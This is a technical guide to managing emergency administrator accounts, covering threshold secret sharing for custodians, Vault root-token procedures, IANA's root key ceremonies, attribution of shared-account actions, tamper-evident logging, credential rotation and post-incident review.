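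With dual authorization, two people each approve a command with their own credentials, so there is no shared secret to steal. It also controls what happens after sign-in, which threshold signing does not do if it protects only the sign-in. However, both people must be able to sign in, which may not be possible during an identity provider outage, and the system carrying out the action must support dual authorization.

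Without either of these, custodians can reduce the risk by combining their shares on a clean, offline computer while all of them watch, and the company can replace the credential afterward. The company also has to check whether another administrator can bypass the custodians by resetting the emergency account's password or registering a new key for it, without anything from the safe.

### Choosing the threshold

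Suppose a company has five custodians, each with a 0.8 probability of being reachable in an emergency and a 0.01 probability of being corrupt, meaning willing to misuse the credential. If these events are independent, the chance that at least k custodians are reachable is the sum of C(5, i) × 0.8ⁱ × 0.2⁵⁻ⁱ for i from k to 5, where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from five. For k = 3, this is 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328, or about 0.942. Replacing 0.8 with 0.01 and 0.2 with 0.99 gives the chance that at least k are corrupt.

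| Threshold k | Enough are reachable | Enough are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.098% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.000005% |

Requiring two custodians instead of one reduces the risk of misuse fiftyfold and barely reduces availability. Requiring four would make the credential unavailable in more than a quarter of emergencies, which is hard to justify for any outage that needs a quick repair.

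Raising the threshold from two shares to three adds 5.1 percentage points to the chance of a failed retrieval and removes 0.097 points from the chance of misuse. If the company expects one emergency in the period that the corruption estimate covers, three is better when misuse would do more than about 53 times as much harm as a failed retrieval. With more emergencies, misuse would have to be even more harmful to justify the higher threshold. Shamir suggests n = 2k − 1 for a robust scheme, which also gives three of five. The company can then still recover the credential if any two shares are lost, and a thief who steals any two cannot.

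A hardware key with a separate PIN can achieve something similar without any mathematics. If two of the five people can open the safe holding the key and the other three know the PIN, someone from each group is reachable 95.2 percent of the time, and the probability that both groups contain a corrupt member is 0.059 percent. For a company whose staff are near the safe, this is probably the best place to start, with a second key kept at another site in case the first building is inaccessible.

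Stricter targets need many more people. In *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), a meeting transcript from ICANN, which coordinates internet names, the engineer Steve Crocker suggested choosing k and n from estimates of collusion and absence. Crocker offered targets such as a one-in-a-million chance of collusion and a one-in-10,000 chance of too many absences, and recalled that an earlier attempt at this calculation had called for "enormously bigger" numbers. With the probabilities above, the smallest scheme that meets both targets has 14 custodians and a threshold of five. Crocker also pointed out that organizations can measure absence but have no data on collusion. The right-hand column of the table is therefore much less certain than the middle one.

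### When custodians fail together

These figures assume that each custodian's absence or dishonesty is independent of the others'. That assumption fails if the custodians share an office. Suppose that in 5 percent of emergencies a storm or power cut closes the building where all five keep their shares. The chance of a successful retrieval with k = 2 then falls from 99.3 to 94.4 percent, and even k = 1 gives only 95.0 percent.

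Custodians who share a time zone all tend to be harder to reach at night. If each is reachable with probability 0.95 by day and 0.65 by night, the average is still 0.8 when emergencies are equally likely at either time. But the chance of reaching at least three of the five at night is only 76.5 percent, compared with 94.2 percent in the table, and a daytime test won't reveal the difference.

Shared management can increase the risk of misuse. If one manager supervises all five custodians, has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, and can pressure them into handing over their shares, the chance of misuse with a threshold of k = 3 rises from 0.001 percent to about 1 percent. A higher threshold would barely help, because the same manager could pressure a fourth person too.

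A company should choose custodians from different teams and sites, make sure no manager supervises enough of them to reach the threshold, and give some of them different working hours. If custodians must meet in person, distance delays access, so a company that expects to need the account within an hour should have enough of them near each storage site.

### HashiCorp Vault's procedure

HashiCorp's Vault stores passwords and keys for other software. HashiCorp describes three layers of encryption: an encryption key protects the data, a root key protects the encryption key, and an unseal key protects the root key. By default, Vault splits the unseal key into shares using Shamir's method. According to *HashiCorp Certified*, a set of training notes from KodeKloud, the default is five shares, any three of which can rebuild the key. After a restart, Vault stays sealed until enough custodians enter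 their shares. It then holds the root key in memory.

Unsealing makes Vault work again but doesn't give anyone administrator powers. Those come with a root token, a credential that permits every operation. HashiCorp's *Regenerate a Vault root token* tells customers to revoke the original token after setting up normal sign-in, and to create a new one only in an emergency:

1. Someone starts an attempt and receives a one-time password and a nonce, a code that identifies this attempt.
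2. That person sends the nonce to the custodians.
3. Each custodian enters a share together with the nonce, and Vault counts the shares.
4. When the count reaches the threshold, Vault gives an encoded root token to whoever entered the last share.
5. Someone uses the one-time password to decode the token.

The person who starts the attempt needs the custodians to finish it, and a custodian who receives the encoded token needs the one-time password to use it. HashiCorp's */sys/generate-root* explains that the person starting the attempt can instead supply a public encryption key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can read the token. Either way, one person ends up with a complete token. The procedure controls how this powerful credential is created, but the custodians still have to watch what its holder does with it.

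The procedure also suits an identity provider outage because it requires no sign-in, though HashiCorp's *Generate root tokens using unseal keys* notes that Vault must be running and unsealed. By design, one operator with root privileges can seal Vault immediately if an intruder appears, but unsealing it takes a quorum.

Many customers replace manual unsealing with Auto Unseal, in which an outside key service or hardware device unlocks Vault automatically. Custodians then hold recovery keys, which can authorize a new root token but cannot decrypt the root key. HashiCorp warns that these keys are not enough to unseal Vault if the outside service fails, so a company could be locked out even if every custodian is reachable and has a valid key. The company should list the key service among the things its emergency repair depends on.

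### The key ceremonies for the internet's root zone

The root zone is the top level of the internet's naming system, where computers learn how to find domains such as .com and .nl. A signing key protects it by letting computers detect forged answers. IANA, the team responsible for this key, keeps it in hardware security modules at sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. These tamper-resistant devices use a key without revealing it. *Signing the root in public* (2025), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, says the modules never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering.

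About four times a year, people meet at one of the sites to use the root zone's key-signing key (KSK). Each site has its own seven custodians, called Crypto Officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven to activate a module. It also bars Crypto Officers from being affiliated with IANA's parent organization or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

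Each officer's smart card stays in a safe deposit box at the site, and the officer keeps a metal key to the box. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) also requires a guard key, which the ceremony administrator holds, to open a box. The boxes are inside one safe and the modules inside another. Different employees know the two combinations, and none of them may enter the safe room without the administrator and a witness. A routine signing requires at least nine people.

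The cards also have a PIN, but IANA's published policy sets it to 11223344 on every card, so it adds no secrecy. The protection comes from control of the cards and the modules. The policy also requires enough officers to stay present while a module is active, so the group's control continues after the cards leave the safe.

On February 11, 2020, the day before a planned ceremony in El Segundo, staff tried to replace the lock on one of the safes. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt didn't move. IANA's head, Kim Davies, recalls in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) that nobody could look inside the safe to see what had broken, and that a careless repair might have triggered more of its defenses. A locksmith needed about 20 hours over two days to drill the safe open.

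The custodians had flights to catch, but three officers, the minimum, were able to stay a few extra days, one custodian wrote in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). They held the ceremony in California on the evening of February 15, already February 16 in universal time. Davies counts a four-day delay. Internet users did not notice it because the ceremony was preparing signatures for April through June. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) also named the Virginia site as a fallback.

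The threshold calculation for custodians does not account for this kind of failure. All the required people were in place, but they depended on one lock. IANA could wait because it had seven weeks to spare and a second site, but a company locked out of its systems may have only hours. A second safe, with its own credential and a different type of lock, would help such a company more than a sixth custodian.

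At the next ceremony, in April 2020, the safes worked, but the pandemic kept the custodians away. They are dispersed around the world to prevent collusion, and Davies describes that dispersal as "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from such an event. When IANA proposed obtaining the custodians' keys in advance or drilling their boxes, Sergey Myasoedov objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without the custodians present would "shatter confidence" in the model.

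IANA had four officers send their credentials to four surrogates in Los Angeles, and the officers watched the ceremony by video and could interrupt it. In *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, Kühne identifies the surrogates as IANA staff. The ceremony therefore still had the required number of people, but they were much less independent, since colleagues in one organization held all the credentials. IANA also signed nine months of material instead of three, so that it wouldn't have to repeat the arrangement soon.

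If too few officers can attend, IANA's current *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) explicitly allows staff to postpone the ceremony or have the officers send in their keys under documented custody. If time runs out, it also allows staff to drill the boxes open while filming themselves. Requiring a minimum number of officers therefore cannot stop IANA from opening the boxes, but it makes secret access much harder. Davies calls undetected access the main threat, because IANA can replace a key that it knows someone has stolen. The same applies to a company's emergency account, because the company can replace a stolen credential if it finds out in time.

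### Custodian turnover and lost shares

Custodians change more often than a company might expect. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 14 Crypto Officers and seven holders of recovery shares, all volunteers whom IANA selected for a long-term role. Only four of the 21 people in place in 2010 still have their positions, and the list shows 19 handovers since then, more than one a year. IANA also keeps 12 backup representatives ready. Employees change jobs too, and Microsoft's 2024 guidance calls for a check of emergency accounts after any change in IT staff, including a new hire.

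When someone leaves, the changes required depend on what that person had. IANA's procedure requires a new combination when an employee who knows one leaves, and a new lock and keys for the box when a Crypto Officer leaves. A recovery share can pass to a new holder in its original bag if the serial number matches and the seal is intact. A password that the person has seen must be changed.

Shamir's method lets a company issue new shares without changing the secret. In the earlier example, it could keep the secret 5 but switch to the line 5 + 9x, which gives new shares of 14, 6 and 15. A thief who combined the old first share, 8, with the new second share, 6, would get 10 instead of 5. But two old shares still produce 5, so if enough former custodians kept their shares, the company must change the secret itself.

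Vault does this in an operation called rekeying. According to HashiCorp's *Key Rotation*, a required minimum number of current custodians must enter their shares, after which Vault creates a new root key and the old shares stop working. The old shares could still open a backup made before the change, so the company should protect or destroy old backups. The operator who runs the procedure would briefly hold all the new shares, but the company can have Vault encrypt each one so that only its custodian can read it. The company can also test the new shares before the switch.

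A company needs to rekey before it loses too many shares, because Vault keeps no spare copy of the root key. If unsealing takes three of five shares, the company can lose two, but losing a third leaves a sealed Vault permanently sealed. If each share has a 5 percent chance of being lost each year and nobody checks for five years, there is an 8 percent chance that fewer than three remain. If the company checks every year and replaces missing shares, the chance is about 0.1 percent a year.

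Each year, IANA asks the holders of its seven recovery shares to prove that they still have them. Five of the seven shares can restore an encrypted backup of the signing key if the modules fail. One holder, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, confirmed possession each year until he died in April 2021. Davies told the ICANN workshop that neither IANA nor the family then knew where his share was. After months of inquiries and probate, relatives traced it to a bank in New York and flew there to have the safe deposit box drilled, and the bag from 2010 was still sealed.

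IANA could have restored the backup without Kaminsky's share, but it had one fewer spare. Issuing a new set of shares would have required all seven holders to travel during the pandemic. Davies concluded that IANA needed an emergency contact for every holder, and under the 2022 procedure IANA now asks holders to name one and to keep records of where their shares are. Crocker suggested encrypting the location and dividing the means of decrypting it among several people, so that after a holder's death they could find the share together but not alone.

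Davies also questioned whether the recovery shares were useful at all. The backups they unlock are in the same facilities as the modules they would replace, and few disasters would destroy every module but spare the backups. A company that splits a backup password among custodians in five cities has the same problem if a fire destroys the building that holds its only copy of the backup.

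## Recording who did what while the account is in use

After the custodians release a credential, the system's log can show who used it only if the account is assigned to one person. An organization chooses between individual and shared accounts when it creates its emergency accounts. If it chooses a shared account, it has to record who is using it by other means during the emergency.

### Shared or personal accounts

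Microsoft recommends shared emergency accounts by default. It suggests, as an alternative, an individual emergency account for each administrator, which "promotes accountability" and lets administrators work from remote locations. *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a similar choice. A company can create a separate emergency user for each of a few administrators. The cloud log then shows which of them signed in, but the company must maintain several sets of long-lived passwords and second factors. Alternatively, it can rely on the root user, the all-powerful identity that comes with every AWS account. It then has only one set of credentials to maintain, but must search its password vault's log to find out who took the password.

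The objections about unreachable people and too many dormant accounts are weaker if only a few administrators have a personal account. If each of four administrators has an independent 0.8 probability of being reachable, the chance of reaching at least one is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8 percent. The chance is lower if all four work in one office, for the same reasons that apply to custodians who share a building.

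A personal account can also put the wrong name in the log. Suppose an administrator named Ortiz has a personal emergency account, and its hardware key and PIN are both in the office safe. Anyone who opens the safe can use the account, and their actions will be logged under Ortiz's name. The company can prevent this by keeping the key in the safe and letting only Ortiz know the PIN. Using the account then requires both Ortiz and someone who can open the safe, so the name in the log is good evidence unless Ortiz has revealed the PIN. However, Ortiz cannot use the account from home.

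Operators can also share emergency powers while signing in separately. AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* describes an arrangement that a payment-technology company tested across more than 50 AWS accounts. Each operator has their own user and second factor, and all of them can take on one emergency role with full control of a cluster, a group of machines that run the company's applications. An operator must have used the second factor within the past hour and must attach a "source identity" to the session. Nobody can change this label during the session, and it appears in every later event in AWS's log. Another rule accepts only the operator's own username as the label, so that they can't enter a colleague's.

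The source identity requirement prevents operators from switching to the role in AWS's web console, so they have to work from the command line. If a team expects to need the console, AWS advises dropping the requirement and accepting weaker attribution. The better record is worth the inconvenience for a team that rehearses with the command line.

Personal accounts, or personal sign-in to a shared role, should be the first choice wherever a system supports them, but some systems don't. AWS lets a company remove the root user's credentials from most accounts in an organization, but the management account at the top keeps its root user, and a few tasks require one. According to AWS, the identity type "Root" in the cloud log means that someone made the request with the account's own credentials. The entry doesn't identify that person, and even if two people must meet to sign in, it looks the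 same whichever two they are.

Network equipment often has a local administrator account for times when it cannot reach the sign-in server. A US defense rule for Juniper network switches, listed on the compliance site ATO Pathways, requires changing this account's credential when administrators who know it leave. This implies that several people know the credential. A shared account is also a sensible backup to personal accounts, in case none of their owners is available.

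### Tying a shared session to people

FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for government use, publishes the requirements for each class of service. In the two stricter classes, people must authenticate individually before they get access to a shared account, according to FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication (IA)*. During an outage, a company has to meet that requirement without its usual identity provider. It can do so in six steps, each of which leaves a record:

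1. **Open an incident.** Someone gives the emergency a number, which everyone then writes on every other record. The number lets an investigator collect the records later and shows what reason people gave at the time. It doesn't show that the emergency was real.
2. **Record the release.** The custodians write down which key they handed over, to whom and when. This proves who received the key, but that person could have passed it to someone else.
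3. **Check in personally.** Each person at the workstation identifies themselves to a system that doesn't depend on the failed one, such as a badge reader with its own list of staff. This shows that someone used a certain badge at a certain time, and it catches people who never signed for the key. It doesn't show who typed.
4. **Use a dedicated workstation.** If the emergency account works only from one machine, investigators know where every action came from. If it also works elsewhere, an uneventful recording from that machine proves very little.
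5. **Record the session.** A screen recording shows what someone entered and what appeared in response, and a camera pointed at the chair shows who was sitting there. Neither proves that a distant system carried out the command, and a script can make hundreds of changes that never appear on the screen.
6. **Have a second person watch.** The witness notes the time, who is typing and what that person says they are about to do. The notes are the only one of these records that captures intent. However, a witness can miss a quick command, misunderstand a complicated one or collude with the typist.

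A witness from another team is less likely to cover for a colleague but may understand less of what is happening on screen. The company can partly solve this by having the typist say each command and its purpose aloud before pressing Enter. It also needs to set the rules for session recording in advance, since a recording may capture passwords or customers' data. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* calls for legal advice when an organization develops and uses session recording.

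### One incident, five actions

Suppose the shared account emergency-admin-1 has two hardware keys, key A at the head office and key B at a backup site. During incident 318, Ruiz and Chen work together at the head office on workstation OPS-3, which has a screen recorder and a camera. Silva works alone at the backup site on workstation DR-1, which has neither. An investigator later collects three records:

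```
RELEASE RECORD (incident 318)
02:33      key A   handed to Ruiz and Chen
02:49      key B   handed to Silva
03:15      key A   back in the safe
03:22      key B   back in the safe

RECORDING OF OPS-3
02:40:50   Ruiz sits down at the keyboard
02:55:20   Chen takes over
03:08:00   Chen signs out

CLOUD AUDIT LOG (emergency-admin-1)
02:46:30   OPS-3   changed policy "Administrator sign-in"
02:51:10   OPS-3   reset the password of a help-desk account
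02:56:05   OPS-3   unblocked a device
03:02:15   DR-1    switched on the backup sign-in policy
03:06:40   DR-1    created administrator account "temp-7"
```

The cloud log lists all five actions under one account name. The recording shows that Ruiz made the first two changes and Chen the third. No camera covered DR-1, but Silva held the only key at that site, so the release record suggests that Silva made the last two. This evidence is weaker than the recording, since Silva could have lent someone the key or left the session open while out of the room.

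| Action | With all three records | Without the recording | Without the release record | Without the cloud log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed policy | Ruiz | Ruiz or Chen | Ruiz | Ruiz, from the screen only |
| Reset password | Ruiz | Ruiz or Chen | Ruiz | Ruiz, from the screen only |
| Unblocked device | Chen | Ruiz or Chen | Chen | Chen, from the screen only |
| Switched on backup policy | Silva, as key holder | Silva, as key holder | Unknown | No sign of the action |
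| Created "temp-7" | Silva, as key holder | Silva, as key holder | Unknown | No sign of the action |

Without the release record, the investigator cannot trace the two actions at the backup site, including the most dangerous one. If the recording is lost, the investigator can still narrow the other three actions to two suspects. A camera and a witness at the backup site would have given all five actions a second source.

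Anyone who uses the new account, "temp-7", will appear in the log under that name, so a search for emergency-admin-1 will miss what they do with it. An investigator therefore has to look for every account, credential and permission created during the session and trace how people used each one.

The recorder's clock and the device's clock also have to agree. Chen took over the account 45 seconds before the device change. If the recorder's clock was a minute slow, the handover happened at 02:56:20, after the change, and Ruiz made the change. The strictest class on FedRAMP's list requires organizations to combine their records into one trail whose times agree to within a set tolerance, which here would have to be less than 45 seconds. Reviewers can avoid the problem by finding the moment when the device change appears on the recorded screen.

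This example also simplifies the cloud log by including workstation names. A sample sign-in record from AWS contains a username, a time and a network address, and a whole office may share one address. The company may need its own network records to identify which machine was used.

### Alerts that reach someone outside the team

Microsoft suggests a query that searches the sign-in log for the account's permanent identifier and sends an alert if it finds any match. It also recommends a high-priority alert when someone changes the account's password or role, or adds a way to sign in. An alert about a new sign-in method could reveal an intruder who registers their own key to use months later.

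Failed sign-in attempts should trigger an alert too, as Hilde argues on Microsoft's community site, because they mean someone knows the account's name and is trying to get in. That person may be an honest administrator who has the wrong credential and needs help quickly.

The query runs only at intervals, so an alert may arrive after the first action. An administrator in *Emergency Access account monitoring*, a thread on Microsoft's community site, found that the shortest available interval was about five minutes. In the opening case, the policy change came 5 minutes and 23 seconds after the sign-in, so the alert might have reached someone just before the change or some time after it.

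The same administrator worried that an intruder could use those minutes to switch off the alert. A reply pointed out that the Global Administrator role does not include control of alerts, which needs a separate Azure permission. But a Global Administrator can grant themselves control over Azure permissions, so the separation only adds a step. The reply also suggested continuously sending the sign-in log to an outside monitoring system. This is a stronger safeguard, but it requires that the emergency account have no powers over that system.

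The alert should also go to someone outside the responding team, because an alert that reaches only Ruiz and Chen doesn't protect against misuse by the two of them. AWS's general guidance recommends notifying the security operations center when someone uses emergency access outside an open incident. That rule limits the number of alerts, but a thief who used the account during a real outage wouldn't trigger one. Since genuine use is rare, a company can send an alert every time, as long as emergency access doesn't become so routine that people ignore the alerts.

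Recipients also need to know how to check whether the use is legitimate. Even when an incident is open, a recipient should call a custodian on a printed number and ask whether the custodians released a key, to whom and for which incident. If no custodian released one, the recipient should treat the sign-in as an intrusion.

The alert has to travel by a route that still works during the outage. After the email failure of November 2026, a company has good reason to add text messages and automated phone calls, both of which Microsoft's alerts support. A sensor on the safe door can warn even earlier, without depending on the cloud.

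Some alerts fail because of small configuration errors. For the payment company's arrangement, AWS warns that an alert rule works only in the region where the cloud records the event, which depends on the operator's settings. A rule in the wrong region never matches anything, and nobody notices until someone tests it. A broken connection can also stop alerts without anyone noticing, so another US defense rule on ATO Pathways requires a central log server to send an immediate alert when it loses contact with a machine it covers.

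### Logs that the account cannot rewrite

An administrator with full powers over a system can usually delete its log. AWS therefore tells customers to send the emergency account's log to a separate account used only for collecting logs. This protects the log only if the emergency account has no powers over the separate account. If it also controls the log storage, the person using it could delete both copies.

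FedRAMP requires logs to be stored on a physically different system only in its strictest class of service. Its catalogue also lists write-once media, which nobody can overwrite, and dual authorization for deleting or moving logs, but no class requires either. Both are worth considering for an emergency account, because the person under investigation may have held the highest privileges in the company.

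Hash chaining makes changes to a log detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and a small change to the text produces a different value. In a chained log, each hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Real systems use hash functions for which it is infeasible to find a second text with the same hash. The toy version below lacks this protection but is simple enough to check by hand. Each entry has a code number, and its hash is the remainder when 5 times the previous hash, plus the code, is divided by 97. The chain starts from 0.

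| Entry | Code | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signed in | 12 | 5 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2. Changed a policy | 40 | 5 × 12 + 40 = 100 | 3 |
| 3. Created an account | 33 | 5 × 3 + 33 = 48 | 48 |
| 4. Signed out | 8 | 5 × 48 + 8 = 248 | 54 |

Suppose an intruder changes entry 3 to "viewed an account", with code 20. Its hash should now be 5 × 3 + 20 = 35, but the log still contains 48, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. A more careful intruder also replaces the last two hashes with 35 and 86. The log is then consistent, and only someone who had stored the original final hash, 54, elsewhere could detect the change.

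Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If the intruder removes entries 3 and 4, the remaining hashes, 12 and 3, are still correct. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs, explains that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. To detect the deletion, a checker needs the latest hash and the number of entries from a source that the intruder doesn't control.

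Adding a secret key to the calculation stops an intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the key. An intruder who controls the whole machine may find the key too. Some systems therefore repeatedly derive a new key from the old one, using a calculation that can't be reversed, and then erase the old one. Someone who breaks in at 03:00 then cannot forge an entry from 02:46. This property is called forward integrity. An intruder can still cut off the end of the log, as *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) points out. One remedy is a single authentication code for all the entries, which a shortened log will no longer match. Nitro, the logging system in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), combines codes in this way.

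An intruder could still delete the whole log or replace it with a new one. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, therefore signs the latest hash at intervals or stores it with a separate trusted service. The interval determines how much recent history could vanish without immediate detection. The emergency session in the opening case lasted 11 minutes, so a company that stored a hash every hour could have lost the record of the entire session. *AuthGuard-R* suggests that high-risk systems store the latest hash after every privileged action, which is practical for an account used a few times a year. If the network is down, the witness can photograph the latest hash and the entry count.

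The company must also decide whom it trusts to hold the evidence. AWS offers integrity checks of this kind for its cloud logs, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that they rely on trusting AWS as the operator, which doesn't help if AWS is a party to the dispute. When the question is which employee used an account, the provider usually has no stake in the answer, so its checks are good enough. A company that might have to prove that the provider's staff made a change needs evidence stored elsewhere. Either way, the company needs a full second copy of the logs, because a stored hash can show that entries are missing but cannot restore them.

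### When logging itself is down

The outage that makes an emergency account necessary may also stop the log. A company can then refuse access until logging works again, or allow it with a substitute record. An attacker who can break the log can exploit either rule, locking out administrators if the company always refuses access or working unseen if it always allows it.

The US catalogue of controls offers an automatic shutdown, full or partial, when logging fails, unless the organization has another way to keep a log. In commentary reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure*, NIST accepts that an organization may judge a logging failure too minor to justify stopping its core work. No FedRAMP class requires the shutdown or the alternative log, so most organizations have to decide this themselves.

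Some companies have already chosen, without noticing, what a server does when it can't write audit records. *Response to audit processing failure* (Hsiao and Wu, 2022), a draft guideline for industrial systems, lists the settings that Linux's audit program offers for a full disk or a disk error, which range from ignoring the problem to halting the machine. The "suspend" setting, despite its cautious name, stops the audit program from writing records while the machine keeps running. A company should check these settings in advance, because a full disk could otherwise shut down the server that its administrators need for the repair.

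Automatic refusal makes more sense for software than for people in an emergency. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a program that lets AI agents change cloud systems only with a valid certificate. In 1,000 simulated cases, the program lost contact with the service that reports revoked certificates, and it rejected every request once its stored information expired after five seconds. The paper proposes a separate emergency path for human operators. A named operator signs an override, and the program sends an alert and records the override permanently in its ledger. This identifies the operator very well, but the ledger is a database that could also fail, and the reported tests do not cover the override.

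A company can roughly calculate whether to repair the log before allowing emergency access. Suppose an outage costs $20,000 an hour and the repair would take three hours, so waiting would cost $60,000. If working without the normal log adds a 0.1 percent chance of serious misuse, allowing access immediately is cheaper on average as long as the misuse would do less than $60 million of harm. Nobody can measure that 0.1 percent accurately, but the calculation shows why the same company might let someone repair a sign-in rule without the normal log and refuse access to its most valuable data.

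Refusing to use the account while the log is down is defensible when the emergency can wait, or when someone can restore the log first without opening the rest of the system. It is also the right choice when the work would expose data whose theft could not be undone, or when the company has no trusted substitute record. Signs of sabotage make the decision harder because they are a reason to refuse ordinary repairs, but the company may need the account immediately to shut the intruder out.

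Allowing access is defensible if delay would do serious harm and the company can meet all of these conditions:

- a manager outside the responding team approves the access and writes down why it cannot wait;
- a local recorder works, and the emergency account has no power to stop it;
- two witnesses, at least one from another team, note each command and who typed it;
- the administrators follow a short written list of permitted tasks, with restoring the log as close to the top as possible;
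- the session has a time limit, and any limits on copying data out stay in force.

The local recorder should be a separate device that captures the picture from the workstation's video cable and has its own storage and power. Recording software on the workstation is a poor substitute because an administrator may be able to switch it off. Before anyone disconnects the device, a witness should photograph its latest hash so that nobody can shorten the recording unnoticed before it reaches the main log.

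Under these conditions, the two administrators in the opening case could reasonably have corrected the faulty sign-in rule without a working cloud log. The change was small and reversible, and a witness could have followed every step. They could not have justified exporting the company's customer records in the same session, even with both witnesses watching.

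## After use: changing the credential, reviewing the session and rehearsing

In example incident 318, Ruiz, Chen and Silva shared the account emergency-admin-1. Both of its hardware keys were back in their safes by 03:22, but the administrator account "temp-7" still existed and the backup sign-in policy was still on. The log also contained no sign-out from workstation DR-1, so Silva's session may have stayed open after the key went back.

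### Closing the emergency in order

A company can close an emergency in six steps:

1. **Declare it over.** The incident lead does this once ordinary administrators have signed in with their own accounts and no responder still needs the emergency account. Someone copies the logs before the clean-up starts.
2. **End live sessions and tokens.** An administrator signs the emergency account out everywhere and cancels any tokens that let programs act for it.
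3. **Rotate the credential.** Two people replace it together and test the new one.
4. **Look for what the session left behind.** This includes new accounts, new keys on existing accounts, new credentials for applications and new exceptions to policies.
5. **Reverse temporary changes.** Administrators do this from their own accounts, one change at a time, and check after each that people can still sign in.
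6. **Reseal and record.** Two custodians seal the new credential, note the envelope's serial number and sign a record of when each step happened.

Changing a password stops only new sign-ins with the old one. After a sign-in, the system usually gives the browser or program a token, a temporary pass that it presents with each later request. If tokens last an hour and a program obtained one at 03:20, it may keep working until 04:20 even if the company changes the password at 03:25. Removing an account's permissions can also take time to take effect. NIST notes in its catalogue of controls that a user removed from a group may keep access until they next try to open the file or other resource.

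Someone who knows the old password could sign in again after the company ends the sessions but before it changes the password, so an administrator should end all sessions once more after the change.

The work of rotation depends on the credential. A password that someone has typed needs changing, and a certificate needs replacing if anyone could have copied its private key. Someone who has returned a hardware key can't sign in without it, so if witnesses watched the key throughout, a new PIN and a check for newly registered keys are probably enough. But Silva worked alone and could have returned an identical-looking key while keeping the real one, so the company should register a new key for that site and cancel the old one.

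Microsoft's advice on regular rotation has changed. In its 2024 guidance, Microsoft told customers to update the credentials at each 90-day check, but its current list has no such step. In a separate workshop guide, Microsoft still asks customers to rotate them every 90 days and immediately after personnel changes. The move from passwords to hardware keys may explain the difference.

Rotating the credential can make the account unusable, for example if someone writes down the new password wrongly. If each rotation has a 1 percent chance of failing like this, a company that rotates after four drills and one emergency in a year has a 4.9 percent chance of at least one failure. Testing the new credential right after each rotation catches the error. Without a test, the company might discover it only at the next drill or during the next outage.

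Changing the credential too early can lock out people who are still repairing the system. Suppose emergency-admin-1 had a password and a vault changed it automatically 30 minutes after its release at 02:33. The change would come at 03:03, before Silva had finished. If the system also ended existing sessions, Silva would need the new password from a vault that the outage might have made unreachable. Faults sometimes return, so it is also sensible to wait briefly after the apparent repair. But if someone may have stolen the credential, the company should replace it at once and move the responders to its other emergency account.

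An administrator searching for leftovers has to list everything that the emergency account created or gained control of, then everything that those accounts and credentials created or controlled, and continue until nothing new appears. In incident 318, the list starts with temp-7 and the help-desk account whose password Ruiz reset. The administrator should also compare the current settings with a backup from before the outage, because this can reveal changes missing from the log. Disabling a suspicious account is safer than deleting it, because the reviewer may need its history.

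### Reviewing the session

Microsoft advises customers to prepare a team that reviews every use of an emergency account. The team decides whether the use was a planned drill, a response to an emergency in which no administrator could use a regular account, or misuse. It then checks whether the logged actions fit the authorized use, because someone can take an improper action during a real emergency.

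Nobody who used the account, released the credential or approved the access should conduct the review. The reviewer needs enough technical knowledge to read the logs and should report to a different manager from those people. A company with only three administrators may have to hire someone from outside. New Zealand government agencies should also email their post-incident reviews to the country's cyber security center, according to *NZISM 3.8 to 3.9*, a list of changes to the country's security manual.

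Microsoft's guidance sets no deadline for the review. Within one working day, a reviewer should confirm who held each key and trace every new account, because an intruder could already be using one. The full review can reasonably take a week, as long as it ends before the system deletes the relevant logs.

The reviewer compares the purpose the responders declared, the actions a manager approved and the actions in the log. According to myctrl.tools' *ISM-1612*, the Australian government's manual limits break-glass accounts to "specific authorised activities", so checking compliance requires a similar comparison. An approved action missing from the log also deserves attention. Perhaps nobody carried it out, or the log is incomplete.

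Suppose the declared purpose of incident 318 was to restore administrator sign-in after a faulty policy blocked it. Okafor, the duty manager, approved four actions by phone. Lindqvist, a reviewer from the audit team, fills in this form:

| Logged action | Person | Approved action | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed policy "Administrator sign-in" | Ruiz | Correct the faulty rule | Matches, and the saved settings show no other change |
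| Reset the password of a help-desk account | Ruiz | None | Unexplained |
| Unblocked a device | Chen | Restore Chen's blocked laptop | Matches |
| Switched on backup sign-in policy | Silva, as key holder | Let essential staff sign in until 04:00 | Matches, and Chen switched it off at 03:55 |
| Created account "temp-7" | Silva, as key holder | Create one account to test the repair | Matches, and Chen disabled it at 03:50 |

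The password reset doesn't serve the declared purpose. The clean-up search had already shown that the help-desk account reset two employees' passwords at 02:58, but resetting passwords is normal help-desk work, so Lindqvist interviews Ruiz and the account's owner, Haddad, separately. Ruiz says a caller who gave Haddad's name asked for a new password at 02:50. Haddad was asleep and called nobody.

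An intruder took advantage of the outage, and the company now has to secure the help-desk account and the two others. If Lindqvist had accepted Ruiz's explanation without asking Haddad, the reset would have looked like a favor to a colleague.

### Blameless about the outage, accountable for access

Many engineering teams hold blameless reviews after outages. They look for the conditions that allowed a mistake to cause damage and don't punish the person who made it, because people who fear punishment may hide what happened. An emergency account also needs a record of who did what. A company can keep that record and still hold blameless reviews if it reviews the outage and the access separately.

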